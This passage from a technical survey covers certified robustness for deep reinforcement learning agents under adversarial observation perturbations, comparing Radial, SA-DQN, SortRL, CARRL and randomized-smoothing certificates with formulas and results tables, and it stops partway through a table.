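Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) provide another example in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. They trained a Pong agent without robust training, using A3C, an algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. The agent's certification rate at $\epsilon = 1/255$ was 0, but it kept its perfect score of 21 under PGD attacks of up to 3/255. At 5/255, its average score fell to about −18. The researchers suggest that the agent's different network design and more random training made it harder to attack, though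 they did not test these explanations separately.

A policy with a rate of 0 may have harmful observations that PGD missed. The attack may also change actions that have little effect on the score. Or there may be no harmful observation, and the relaxation may be too loose to prove it. An exact verifier could distinguish these cases at a given step, if it finished in time.

A policy that ignores its observations and always takes the same action has a rate of 1.000, however badly it plays, so the rate is meaningful only alongside the ordinary score. Even a rate of 1.000, as in Pong, covers only the episodes that researchers tested.

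The certification rate of 0.475 in RoadRunner is the hardest result to interpret. The attack did not lower the score, but more than half of the actions had no certificate. The possible paths multiply at every uncertified step, so the rate alone gives no useful lower bound on the return.

### Penalising the mistakes that matter

SA-DQN's penalty considers only the action most likely to overtake the preferred one, even if that action would be almost as good. Oikarinen and colleagues' method, Radial, gives more weight to mistakes that would cost more. Its training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss, which for a Q-network is

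$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \sum_{y} D_y \,\max\bigl(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac12 D_y\bigr), \qquad D_y = \max\bigl(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $y$ is an alternative, and the bars mark upper and lower limits over the perturbation set. $D_y$ is how much worse $y$ looks than $a$ without a perturbation. Suppose the upper limit for $y$ exceeds the lower limit for $a$ by 0.1. If $D_y$ is 0.1, $y$ adds 0.015 to the loss. If $D_y$ is 0.8, it adds 0.4, about 27 times as much. If $D_y$ is 0, it adds nothing, however much the two ranges overlap.

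Radial computes its bounds with plain intervals, which Zhang and colleagues had considered too loose. It trained in 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. In RoadRunner, it certified 99.4 per cent of actions, compared with 60.2 per cent for the SA-DQN network that Oikarinen and colleagues tested. These results fit the finding that loose bounds can train better networks, but the two methods also use different losses, so the bounds alone may not explain the difference.

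Oikarinen and colleagues also propose greedy worst-case reward, which measures the effect of an attack over a whole episode. At each step, it uses the computed limits to list every action that a perturbation might trigger, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value. This requires only one run per episode. An exhaustive version tries every listed action at every step. It gives a true lower bound on the return if the policy and the game are both deterministic, but the number of runs grows exponentially.

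The greedy measure estimates the worst-case return but is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. It can be too low because loose limits may include actions that no perturbation can trigger, and too high because the action with the lowest Q-value now may not lead to the worst outcome later. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with the exhaustive version on 80-frame episodes of Freeway. The two agreed perfectly at three perturbation sizes, and at two others they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, with the greedy measure too high in the other three. Such short episodes provide little evidence about its accuracy over a full game.

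In RoadRunner, the SA-DQN network averaged 44,300 under PGD attack but scored 0 on the greedy measure. This suggests either that the network has a serious weakness that its certification rate of 60.2 per cent doesn't reveal, or that the bounds on this network are too loose to tell. Radial scored 44,445 under PGD and 45,770 on the greedy measure, so allowing for the worst-looking action at every step made no difference beyond ordinary variation.

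In Pong, SA-DQN's certification rate at $\epsilon = 1/255$ was 100 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for Radial. But when the attack grew to 5/255, SA-DQN's average score fell to about −20, while Radial still scored 21.

Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on 200 levels of three games from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. In CoinRun, the Radial agent scored lower than the ordinary agent on the training levels, 7.1 against 8.3. On a wider range of levels, both scored about 6.7 without an attack. Under an attack of size 5/255, the ordinary agent fell to 3.4 while the Radial agent stayed at 6.7. Oikarinen and colleagues refuse to call such training a "certified defence", because it provides no certificate for inputs that nobody has checked.

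### Limiting sensitivity by design

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, avoid relaxations by building a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning that if every input changes by at most $\epsilon$, each action's score also changes by at most $\epsilon$. In their method, SortRL, each unit adds a learned constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The weights are fixed, so training adjusts only the constants. They are also positive and add up to no more than 1, so each unit is 1-Lipschitz and the whole network is too.

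This means that certifying an action takes little more computation than one ordinary run of the network, which gives the scores. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower the best action's score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $\epsilon$, so the choice provably stays the same if their scores differ by more than $2\epsilon$. For example, if the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the choice is certified for any perturbation smaller than 0.15.

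The SortRL network is hard to train because every unit's output is positive or zero, so the outputs build up from layer to layer unless the network subtracts each layer's average. During reinforcement learning, the observations change as the agent improves, which keeps shifting those averages. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary network first and record 100,000 of its observations and actions in each video game. They then train the SortRL network to copy those actions while increasing its margins.

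The following table compares four methods on the Atari games, using figures from Nie and colleagues. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the percentage of actions certified at $\epsilon = 1/255$.

| Method | Freeway | RoadRunner | Pong | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, relaxed penalty | 30.0; 100 | 45,870; 60.20 | 21; 100 | 1,238; 97.63 |
| Worst-case-aware training | 31.2; 99.90 | 44,156; 98.41 | 21; 59.05 | 1,220; 96.75 |
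| Radial | 33.2; 99.82 | 44,495; 99.42 | 21; 89.49 | 1,350; 98.17 |
| SortRL | 33.9; 99.94 | 43,697; 99.98 | 21; 100 | 1,324; 99.69 |

SortRL certified more than 99.6 per cent of actions in each of the four games and scored about as well as ordinary networks. In these games, it is no longer hard to train a policy for which nearly every individual action can be proved to stay the same under a perturbation of one brightness level. But even a certification rate of 99.98 per cent leaves about one action in every 5,000 uncertified.

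At 5/255, SortRL lost less than 1.7 per cent of its score on average under PGD, compared with about 18 per cent for Radial. These losses were measured using attacks rather than proved, and the certification rates in the table apply only to 1/255. Limiting sensitivity can also reduce performance when there is no attack. In MountainCar and LunarLander, two simple control problems, SortRL then scored slightly below its teacher.

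### Does a smaller bound mean a safer policy?

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* claims that removing weights from a network can only improve its certified robustness. The theorem builds on the earlier bound on how much value an adversary can take, which is a large constant $\alpha$ times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities. It replaces that change with a quantity computed from the weight matrices $W_\ell$ of the network's layers. For ReLU networks, the result is

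$$\max_s \bigl[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\bigr] \le \alpha\, c\, \tilde L\, \epsilon, \qquad \tilde L = \prod_{\ell} \min\Bigl\{ \|W_\ell\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1 \|W_\ell\|_\infty} \Bigr\}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the type of policy. All three norms depend only on the absolute values of the weights, so setting a weight to zero can lower them but never raise them. The computed bound therefore falls or stays the same, but this does not show that the policy's actual vulnerability does too.

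The two-unit policy gives a counterexample. Suppose it chooses between two actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a score of $0.25 + h_1 - h_2$ for the first and 0 for the second. Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ always cancel, it picks the first action 56 per cent of the time whatever it observes, so an adversary cannot affect its choices. Removing the weight on $h_1$ changes the first score to $0.25 - h_2$, and the probability of the first action drops to 32 per cent at $x = 1$. This lowers the bound by 29 per cent, but an adversary can now influence the policy by altering its observations.

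The bound is also often too large to be useful. For a policy with discrete actions, a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.075$, it is about 371 times $\tilde L$. An adversary can reduce the discounted return by at most 100, so the bound is informative only if $\tilde L$ is below about 0.27. Removing every weight in one layer reduces $\tilde L$ to zero, but the resulting policy ignores its observations.

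The paper acknowledges that the bound can be loose and that it need not keep falling during training, because gradient steps can enlarge the remaining weights. Its experiments are more informative about actual policies. On three simulated robots, moderate pruning raised returns under attack to between 1.1 and 1.6 times those of unpruned networks trained with the smoothness penalty. The gains were smaller against an attack guided by the agent's own value estimates. Pruning may well be useful, but Walker2d's robustness collapsed once pruning passed 50 per cent, even though removing weights never raises the bound.

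### What reinforcement learning makes harder

Image labels stay fixed during training, but a Q-network's targets change because each one adds the reward just received to an estimate of future value from a slightly older copy of the network. SA-DQN's penalty also protects whichever action the network currently prefers, right or wrong, so a strong penalty too early in training may reinforce the network's mistakes. The long initial period without a penalty is consistent with this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report an experiment that isolates the effect. They did find that updating the older copy every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000 helped SA-DQN converge in RoadRunner, which suggests that changing targets hinder training in at least one game.

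The training data also depend on the policy, so the observations shift during reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues trained SortRL to copy a finished teacher for this reason. Their good results suggest that it helps to learn the task first and robustness afterwards, but they also changed the network design. Copying is not enough by itself. RS-DQN, a 2019 method that also trains a second network to imitate the first, averaged only 12,107 in RoadRunner and 239 in BankHeist without an attack. To separate the effect of copying from that of the network design, researchers would have to train the same network on the same bound twice, once from rewards and once from a fixed set of recorded actions.

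Bounds on single observations cannot make up for limited exploration. The penalty covers only false observations near the true states that the agent visits in training. An adversary who changes a few actions during use may lead the agent to true states it has rarely or never visited, where training has neither taught it good actions nor widened its margins. Training against attacks takes the agent to such states, but it can disrupt learning. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training frames in RoadRunner without a penalty, the agent's average score was 22,944 in ordinary play and 14 under attack.

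Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have so few defences because its training data keeps changing and because it is difficult to work out which action earned a later reward. This is plausible, but bound-based training reached high certification rates in all four Atari games despite these difficulties, which limits how much they can explain. However, the games are simple and the perturbations are small.

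## Choosing actions by their worst case at run time

Even a robustly trained policy usually has some steps at which no verifier can certify its preferred action. The agent must still act at those steps, and flagging the decision as sensitive does not tell it which action to take. Everett and colleagues call choosing the best action under a known limit on observation error the robust decision-making problem. Their method, Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep RL (CARRL), which Lütjens and colleagues introduced in 2019, leaves a trained deep Q-network unchanged. At every step, it computes a guaranteed lower bound on each action's Q-value over all the true states that the observation could represent, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound.

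The two problems can have different answers. Suppose action A is worth between 5 and 9 and action B between 4 and 6. B may be better in some of the possible states, so a verifier flags the choice of A as sensitive. CARRL still takes A because its worst case is 5, while B's is 4. CARRL doesn't guarantee that its action stays the same under every allowed perturbation, which is the guarantee that an action certification rate measures.

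### From bounds to a choice

The agent sees only the observation $\hat s$. If an adversary can move each entry by no more than its limit in $\epsilon$, the true state must lie within the same limits of $\hat s$. The exact robust choice is the action with the highest worst-case value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q_{\min}(\hat s,a), \qquad Q_{\min}(\hat s,a) = \min_{s' \in B(\hat s,\epsilon)} Q(s',a)$$

CARRL replaces this exact minimum with a lower bound $Q_l$ from Fast-Lin, whose linear function $w_a \cdot s' + b_a$ stays below the network's output for action $a$. With a separate error limit for each input, the minimum of that function is

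$$Q_l(\hat s,a) = w_a \cdot \hat s + b_a - \|\epsilon \odot w_a\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $p$ is the norm that limits the perturbation. If every entry can be wrong independently ($p=\infty$), the last term is $\sum_i \epsilon_i |w_{a,i}|$. Suppose a heading's linear function has a slope of 0.3 per metre in the obstacle's $x$-position and −0.4 per metre in its $y$-position, with errors of up to 0.1 and 0.2 metres. CARRL then subtracts 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11. An input with a limit of zero, such as the agent's own goal, adds nothing.

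A small example shows how the choice depends on the bounds. In the table, the range covers all possible true states.

| Action | Value at the observation | Range | Exact lower bound | Looser lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5 to 6 | 5 | 1 |

The ordinary rule takes action 1 because 8 is more than 5.5. CARRL with exact bounds takes action 2, which is worth at least 5 in every possible state. If a loose relaxation gives a lower bound of only 1 for action 2, CARRL takes action 1 instead. The bound is still correct, but the guaranteed value of the agent's choice falls from 5 to 2.

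### When the choice is the exact optimum

Everett and colleagues prove that the exact rule avoids an action that could be bad whenever another action is better across the whole set. In the example, action 1 could be worth only 2 and action 2 is always worth at least 5, so the exact rule never takes action 1. CARRL has the same guarantee only if its bounds are tight enough.

CARRL is certain to match the exact rule if its computed bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minima, even if the bounds are loose. If both bounds in the example were 4 too low, they would be −2 and 1, and CARRL would still take action 2. The bounds are exact if every ReLU is always on or always off over the perturbation set, which a program can check at each step. With large errors, though, many ReLUs usually don't meet this condition.

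Sampling states from the set can also show which action has the better worst case. The network's value for an action at any sampled state is at least as high as that action's exact minimum over the set. If action 1 has a value of 2 at one sampled state, and the computed lower bound for action 2 is 5, then action 2 has the better worst case. This check can succeed even if many units are undecided.

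### The certificate of suboptimality

CARRL also bounds how much value the agent gives up by not knowing the true state $s$. With $Q_u$ as the computed upper bound and $a_C$ as CARRL's action, the certificate is

$$0 \le \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_C) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(\hat s,a) - Q_l(\hat s,a_C)$$

The best action at the true state is worth at most the highest upper bound, and CARRL's action is worth at least its own lower bound. The certificate is the difference between these bounds, which limits how much worse CARRL's action can be than the best one. In the example, the certificate for action 2 is 10 − 5 = 5. After the bound loosens and CARRL takes action 1, the certificate rises to 10 − 2 = 8.

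This certificate is looser than necessary, because the highest upper bound may belong to the chosen action itself. The only alternative to action 1 is action 2, which is worth at most 6, so the agent gives up at most 6 − 2 = 4, not 8. If one action were worth 7 to 9 and the other 5 to 6, the published certificate would allow a loss of 2 even though the first is provably better.

Leaving the chosen action out of the maximum also shows that CARRL guards against low values, not against regret. In the original example, action 2 could fall short of the best alternative by as much as 5, and action 1 by at most 4. An agent minimizing its worst-case regret would take action 1, but CARRL takes action 2 because its worst-case value is higher.

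### Collision avoidance

Everett and colleagues trained a Q-network with two layers of 64 units on perfect observations, in the simulation where an agent picks one of 11 headings to avoid an obstacle. They then perturbed the obstacle's observed position with uniform noise or with an attack, and ran 100 trials for each of five random seeds in each setting. The obstacle travelled straight to its own goal without giving way.

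The ordinary agent collided more often under more noise or stronger attacks, and a larger $\epsilon$ in CARRL reduced collisions. The average reward rose until $\epsilon$ reached about 0.1 metres and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2 metres, the agent ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues give two explanations. Large perturbation sets include states that the network rarely saw in training, where its Q-values are poor. Even with a perfect network, the agent could flee or stop if every heading might end in a collision, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

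The same caution helped in an experiment outside CARRL's intended use. The agent saw the obstacle's true position, but the obstacle sometimes steered towards the agent's projected path. Because CARRL allowed for errors in the obstacle's position, the agent kept farther away and collided less often, though its reward improved less than it did with false observations. No certificate applies here, because the danger comes from how the obstacle moves.

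A simpler defence is to treat the obstacle as larger than it is. In the two situations that Everett and colleagues plotted, this defence gave every action a value below CARRL's lower bound, making it even more cautious than CARRL.

The attack in these experiments was fairly weak. It took a single gradient step towards an observation that would make an ordinary Q-network choose its worst action. An adversary who knew about CARRL might place the obstacle where every heading looks dangerous, so that the agent runs away. The experiments do not show how much such an attack would reduce the agent's reward.

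### Cartpole and Pong

In cartpole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 200. Everett and colleagues used a tiny network with two layers of four units. An attack that changed each of the four inputs by up to 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's average score from 200 to 105. CARRL with $\epsilon = 0.1$ restored it to 200. In the 2019 experiments, uniform noise of up to 0.25 on every input lowered the score from 199 to 141, and CARRL with $\epsilon = 0.05$ raised it to 180.

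The guarantee covers the attack, because a limit of 0.1 contains every error of up to 0.075. It does not cover the noise of up to 0.25. Each input has a one-in-five chance of being within the limit of 0.05 used there, so all four are within it at only about one step in 625. The guarantee also fails to cover the noise in an episode that Lütjens and colleagues use to illustrate collision avoidance. The noise was up to 0.4 metres in each direction and $\epsilon$ was 0.1, so the true position lay inside the assumed square at about one step in 16. CARRL clearly helped in both cases, but only as a cautious rule of thumb, without a guarantee against the noise.

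Under uniform noise, the $\epsilon$ that gave the most reward was consistently smaller than the largest possible error, whereas under attack it was close to the attack's size. A developer whose sensors are noisy may therefore have to choose between higher reward and a valid certificate.

For Pong, Everett and colleagues allowed the adversary only to shift the ball down by up to seven pixels. The ordinary agent then moved its paddle too low and missed. Because there are only a few possible shifts, CARRL could run the network on each one and find the exact minimum without relaxation. Over 50 games per setting, its reward peaked when $\epsilon$ roughly matched the attack, then fell as the agent became too cautious. The experiment shows that the decision rule works with a larger network and with images, but the defence was given the exact way the adversary would alter the screen. The experiment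 does not show that CARRL could handle small changes to all 28,224 inputs at once, where it would have to rely on computed bounds.

### How tight the bounds need to be

CARRL is fast enough for many robots. When it computed the bounds for all actions in parallel on one desktop processor, a decision took 0.68 milliseconds in cartpole and 1.85 in collision avoidance, compared with 0.24 and 0.30 for the network alone. The 2019 version processed the 11 headings one at a time and took about 20 milliseconds.

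Everett and colleagues also tested whether slower, tighter bounds would improve the agent's decisions. They replaced Fast-Lin with linear programming over the triangle relaxation, which gives a bound $Q_{\mathrm{LP}}$ between Fast-Lin's and the exact minimum:

$$Q_l(\hat s,a) \le Q_{\mathrm{LP}}(\hat s,a) \le Q_{\min}(\hat s,a) \le Q(s,a)$$

For $\epsilon$ below 0.1, the two versions chose the same action at more than 99 per cent of steps over 60 episodes, and their rewards were similar throughout. Fast-Lin's looser bounds act like a somewhat larger $\epsilon$, so it did slightly better when $\epsilon$ was too small for the attack and slightly worse when $\epsilon$ was too large.

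The comparison does not show how often either version matches the exact rule, because linear programming is also a relaxation. At larger errors, the bounds can be far off. For the rightmost heading in one example, the lowest value Everett and colleagues found by sampling was 0.3, while Fast-Lin's bound was 0.16. That gap could easily change the ranking of actions in a task where the penalty for a collision is 0.25 and the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

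Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, tightened the bounds further by splitting the perturbation set. Their method samples the network's outputs, then repeatedly halves the piece whose bound lies furthest outside the sampled range. With an uncertainty of 0.5 metres in each direction, the agent reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided the other agent.

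This result is compatible with the earlier comparison, because the uncertainty was at least five times as large as the errors at which Fast-Lin and linear programming almost always agreed, and splitting can tighten bounds beyond what the triangle relaxation allows. But the 7 seconds come from a single illustrated scenario. Splitting also suits this task unusually well, because only two of the network's 11 inputs are uncertain.

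### What the Q-values leave out

CARRL bounds the network's value estimates, which Everett and colleagues assume equal the true optimal values after training. If the estimates are off by at most $\alpha$, the lower bounds fall and the upper bounds rise by $\alpha$. CARRL still chooses the same action, but its certificate must grow by $2\alpha$. Everett and colleagues give no way to find $\alpha$, and a cautious agent may move into unfamiliar states where $\alpha$ is large.

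Even correct Q-values give the expected return only if the agent sees the true state from the next step on, so under continued attack the return may fall below $Q_l$. Liang and colleagues, who developed worst-case-aware training, make this criticism of step-by-step bounds on Q-values in general, noting that an action that looks safe now may lead to states that are very vulnerable to later attacks.

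They illustrate the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe without an attack. At the fork, a small error in the agent's position barely changes the value of either route, so the shorter one, past the bomb, can have a high lower bound and CARRL may take it. If that route later becomes so narrow that any step might hit the bomb, given the possible error in position, even the most cautious choice cannot protect the agent.

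The certificate of suboptimality holds up better than the lower bound. Kakade and Langford proved a standard result in 2002, the performance difference lemma, which implies that the total expected loss is the discounted sum of the losses at each step, measured with the optimal Q-values. If $c_t$ is CARRL's certificate at step $t$, then

$$\text{best return with true observations} - \text{CARRL's return under attack} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t c_t$$

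This remains true if the adversary falsifies every observation, because each certificate covers the mistake made at its own step. On the narrow path, the certificates would become large, but only after the agent had passed the fork. Before the episode starts, a developer could guarantee a return only by bounding the certificates in every state the adversary could bring about.

The sum also grows quickly. In the obstacle simulation, the undiscounted return can vary by at most 1.25. A certificate of 0.05 at each of 100 steps adds up to 5, so the bound rules out no possible return. Even if every certificate were zero, a network error of 0.01 would add 0.02 per step, or 2 over the episode. CARRL's guarantee is therefore useful for a single decision, but a useful lower bound on a whole episode's return needs other methods.

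If no allowed false observation changes the best action, as Li and colleagues assume, the ordinary Q-values stay correct under continued attack, but then the agent would not need CARRL.

### Pessimism during training

Worst-case-aware training is a more direct remedy because it learns values that account for later attacks. Liang and colleagues prove that its update, if computed exactly and repeated, converges to the return from an action when the strongest adversary falsifies every later observation. If a relaxation overestimates the set of actions the adversary can trigger, the result is a lower bound on that return. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines worst-case values this way.

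However, these values could not simply replace CARRL's ordinary ones, because they describe one fixed policy, and CARRL changes the agent's policy when it chooses different actions.

Sun and Zheng resolve the mismatch by using the worst-case rule during training as well. Their algorithm simulates an attack on the next observation, picks the agent's cautious action in response, and learns from that action's value in the true state. The Q-values therefore estimate the return of an agent that acts cautiously while under attack. However, the version for large problems provides no certificate.

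Their experiments also show that the worst-case rule can fail on its own. In Pong, with changes of up to 15 brightness levels per pixel, an agent that applied the rule to random samples from the whole perturbation set lost every point. An agent that first cleaned the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, scored 18.8 without the rule and 19.3 with it. Knowing which states were plausible helped far more than being cautious about all of them. One reason is that the observation may be off by $\epsilon$ and the agent considers states up to $\epsilon$ from the observation, so the worst state it considers can be up to $2\epsilon$ from the true one.

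### Beyond a short list of actions

CARRL compares a small number of actions, which suits 11 headings but not motor torques that can take any value. With continuous torques, the agent would have to search infinitely many actions for the one with the best worst case. It could compare a fixed set of actions instead, but five torque levels for each of six joints make 15,625 combinations. At 2 milliseconds each, checking them one after another would take about half a minute per decision, and the certificate would cover only the actions in that set. Everett and colleagues left continuous actions as an open question, and Everett listed it again in his 2021 tutorial.

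Liang and colleagues handle continuous actions, but during training rather than at run time. They use 50 steps of gradient descent to search for the most harmful action a perturbation could trigger. The search can miss that action, so it doesn't produce a certificate.

Everett and colleagues extended CARRL to policies that choose among a few actions without estimating Q-values. The network in such a policy gives each action a score, which it converts into a probability, and CARRL takes the action whose score has the highest lower bound. These bounds are as sound as those on Q-values. However, the scores determine how likely the policy is to choose each action and don't estimate the reward it will bring, so this version cannot bound how much reward a mistake would lose.

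## Sampling certificates for the return of an episode

A verifier that certifies every action in an episode also certifies its return, but a few uncertified steps make the return much harder to certify. At each of them, the adversary may be able to trigger any of the $m$ available actions, and each action leads to different observations. If every path contains $n$ uncertified steps, a verifier may have to follow up to $m^n$ sequences of actions. An episode of 2,000 steps with 99 per cent of its actions certified still has 20 uncertified steps, which with six available actions allow up to about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ sequences.

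Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to search the tree of possible actions efficiently. The other is to ignore individual actions, run the policy many times with random noise added to its observations, and work out how far an attack could lower the returns. In practice, both use smoothed policies, which act on observations with added noise. Their guarantees therefore apply to the smoothed policy rather than the original network, and hold with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent.

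### Searching the tree of actions

Wu and colleagues search the tree with a method called CROP-LoRE. At each step, the agent makes many copies of its observation, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and averages the network's Q-values over the copies. It then takes the action with the highest average. These averages change slowly as the observation changes, because two nearby observations produce noisy copies with almost the same distribution.

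Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible Q-value and 1 the highest. The best action cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean size below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\bigr]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.6$, the radius is about 0.014. More noise increases the first factor, but it also tends to bring the averages closer together, so the best noise level depends on the task.

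Replacing $q_2$ with the average for the third-best action gives the radius below which the agent can only take one of the best two, and so on for each lower-ranked action. The search starts at $\epsilon = 0$, where there is only one path, and raises $\epsilon$ to the next value at which a new action becomes possible. If the radii for the second and third actions in some state are 0.02 and 0.05, the search follows two branches from that state at $\epsilon = 0.03$ and three at $\epsilon = 0.06$. The lowest return on any path is the certified lower bound for that $\epsilon$.

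The search doesn't explore the same state twice, so it can be much shorter than trying every sequence. An agent that moves left or right on a straight track for 20 steps has about a million possible sequences, but only 231 combinations of step and position. If rewards are never negative, the search can also drop a path once its reward so far reaches the lowest return already found. In the worst case, though, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

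The method requires a deterministic environment, and each search covers a single starting state. False observations are also easiest to defeat in this setting. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a deterministic Atari game could memorise a winning sequence of actions and ignore the screen. They therefore used versions of the games that randomly repeat some of the agent's actions.

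The theorem concerns the exact average over all possible noise, but the agent averages a limited number of samples. Near the edge of the certified radius, the top two averages may be almost equal, so sampling error can make the agent take the wrong action. The confidence level also applies to each state separately, so over a tree of thousands of states, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be large unless the developer sets a very strict level for each state.

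Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods. On Freeway, the policy trained with Radial had the highest certified returns. On Pong, SA-DQN with the relaxed penalty did best, but the search found useful bounds only with little noise and very small perturbations. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell regularly as the ball crossed the screen, so robust training could focus on the moments when the agent is most vulnerable.

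### Why the proof for classifiers fails

Kumar and colleagues use a simpler noisy policy, in which the agent adds one random draw of Gaussian noise to its observation at each step and acts on the result. This takes almost no extra computation. Over many episodes without an attack, the return reaches some threshold with probability $p$, and the certificate bounds how far an adversary can reduce that probability.

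The adversary has a total budget $B$ for the episode:

$$\sqrt{\|\delta_1\|_2^2 + \|\delta_2\|_2^2 + \dots + \|\delta_H\|_2^2} \;\le\; B$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the error that the adversary adds at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The adversary can divide its budget among the steps in any way. In Pong, it might add no error while the ball is far away and use the whole budget as the ball nears the paddle.

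A standard 2019 proof by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter covers noise of this kind for image classifiers. The noisy image follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the true image, and an attack shifts the centre without changing the shape. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about distinguishing two distributions, shows that the classifier most affected by this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to it. This gives an exact formula for the worst case.

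This argument fails for an episode because the adversary can react to the agent's actions. Suppose the agent turns left if its noisy observation is below zero and right otherwise. Its first turn then reveals something about the noise it drew. The adversary can push the second observation up after a left turn and down after a right turn. Across many episodes, the pairs of noisy observations then form two pieces shifted in opposite directions instead of one shifted Gaussian, so the classifier's proof doesn't apply.

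### How the lemma repairs it

Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting during the episode does not help the adversary in the worst case. They first show that the adversary gains nothing by acting at random, since some deterministic rule for choosing the errors does at least as much damage. They then work backwards from the end of the episode.

Consider the last two steps at which the adversary adds an error. Given everything that has happened up to then, its remaining budget is fixed and the noise still to come is an ordinary Gaussian. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction looks the same from every angle, so the worst-case probability depends on the combined length of the two errors and not on their direction. The adversary can therefore spend the whole remaining budget on the earlier of the two steps without weakening the worst case. Repeating this moves the entire budget to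 a single entry of the first observation. At that point, the adversary has seen nothing to react to, and the classifier's formula applies:

$$\Pr[\text{threshold met under attack}] \;\ge\; \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\bigr)$$

If the noisy policy meets the threshold in 99 per cent of episodes and the budget equals the noise level, the policy still meets it in at least 91 per cent of episodes under any attack. The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows.

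| Success rate without an attack | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

The theorem requires no knowledge of the network or the environment, and it holds even when the state is only partly visible. It also applies to any event that an observer can check at the end of an episode, such as whether the agent stayed safe. If the noisy policy collides in 0.1 per cent of episodes without an attack, an adversary with $B = \sigma$ can raise that to at most 1.8 per cent.

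To certify an average return, the method applies the formula to every possible threshold and adds up the results. In cartpole, which gives 1 point per step, the average return is the sum of the agent's chances of surviving to each step. An agent that survives all 200 steps in 99 per cent of episodes is therefore guaranteed to average more than 181 points against an adversary with $B = \sigma$.

Wu and colleagues derived a similar bound on percentiles of the return, for an adversary who may add an error of size up to $\epsilon$ at each step. Their proof assumes the errors are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an adversary who adapts. But their formula is the same as the one above with $B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$, so the newer lemma extends it to adaptive adversaries. Their bound on the average return is much weaker. At $B = \sigma$, it subtracts 80 per cent of the range of possible returns,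 whereas applying the formula at every threshold never subtracts more than 38 per cent.

### How many episodes a certificate needs

Nobody knows $p$, so developers must estimate it from sampled episodes. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each certificate and a confidence level of 95 per cent. Even if the agent succeeds in all 10,000, they can conclude only that its true success rate is at least 99.97 per cent at that confidence level. The guaranteed rate under attack then falls below one half at a budget of about $3.4\sigma$. Extending this to $4\sigma$ would take about 95,000 episodes without a failure, and $5\sigma$ would take more than 10 million.

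The statistical method also affects the result. One inequality bounds the sampling error at all thresholds at once. With 10,000 episodes, it allows for an error of about 1.4 percentage points at every threshold, which lowers the limit for a perfect record from $3.4\sigma$ to about $2.2\sigma$. For cartpole, Kumar and colleagues instead estimated the chance of surviving to each step separately, with a stricter confidence level for each, and obtained slightly better certificates.

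Sampling is practical in a simulator. An episode of Freeway took about 1.4 seconds, so 10,000 run one after another would take just under four hours. On a physical robot, 10,000 one-minute episodes would take about a week of continuous operation.

The episodes must also draw their starting states from the distribution the agent will face in use, and the guarantee is an average over that distribution. Suppose one start in a hundred always leads to failure and the rest always lead to success. The success rate is 99 per cent and the certificate at $B = \sigma$ is 91 per cent, but an agent that begins from the bad start has no guarantee.

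### Converting between budgets

To compare the usual Atari limit of 1/255 per pixel at every step with $B$, we must convert it to a total Euclidean budget. An 84 by 84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so changing each by 1/255 gives a Euclidean size of $\sqrt{7056}/255$, or 0.33. Over 1,000 frames, the total is $0.33\sqrt{1000}$, or 10.4.

The next table gives the total budget needed to cover several such attacks. The last column gives the noise at which an agent with a 99 per cent success rate would keep a guaranteed success rate of 50 per cent.

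| Attack at every step | Steps | Total budget B | Noise σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
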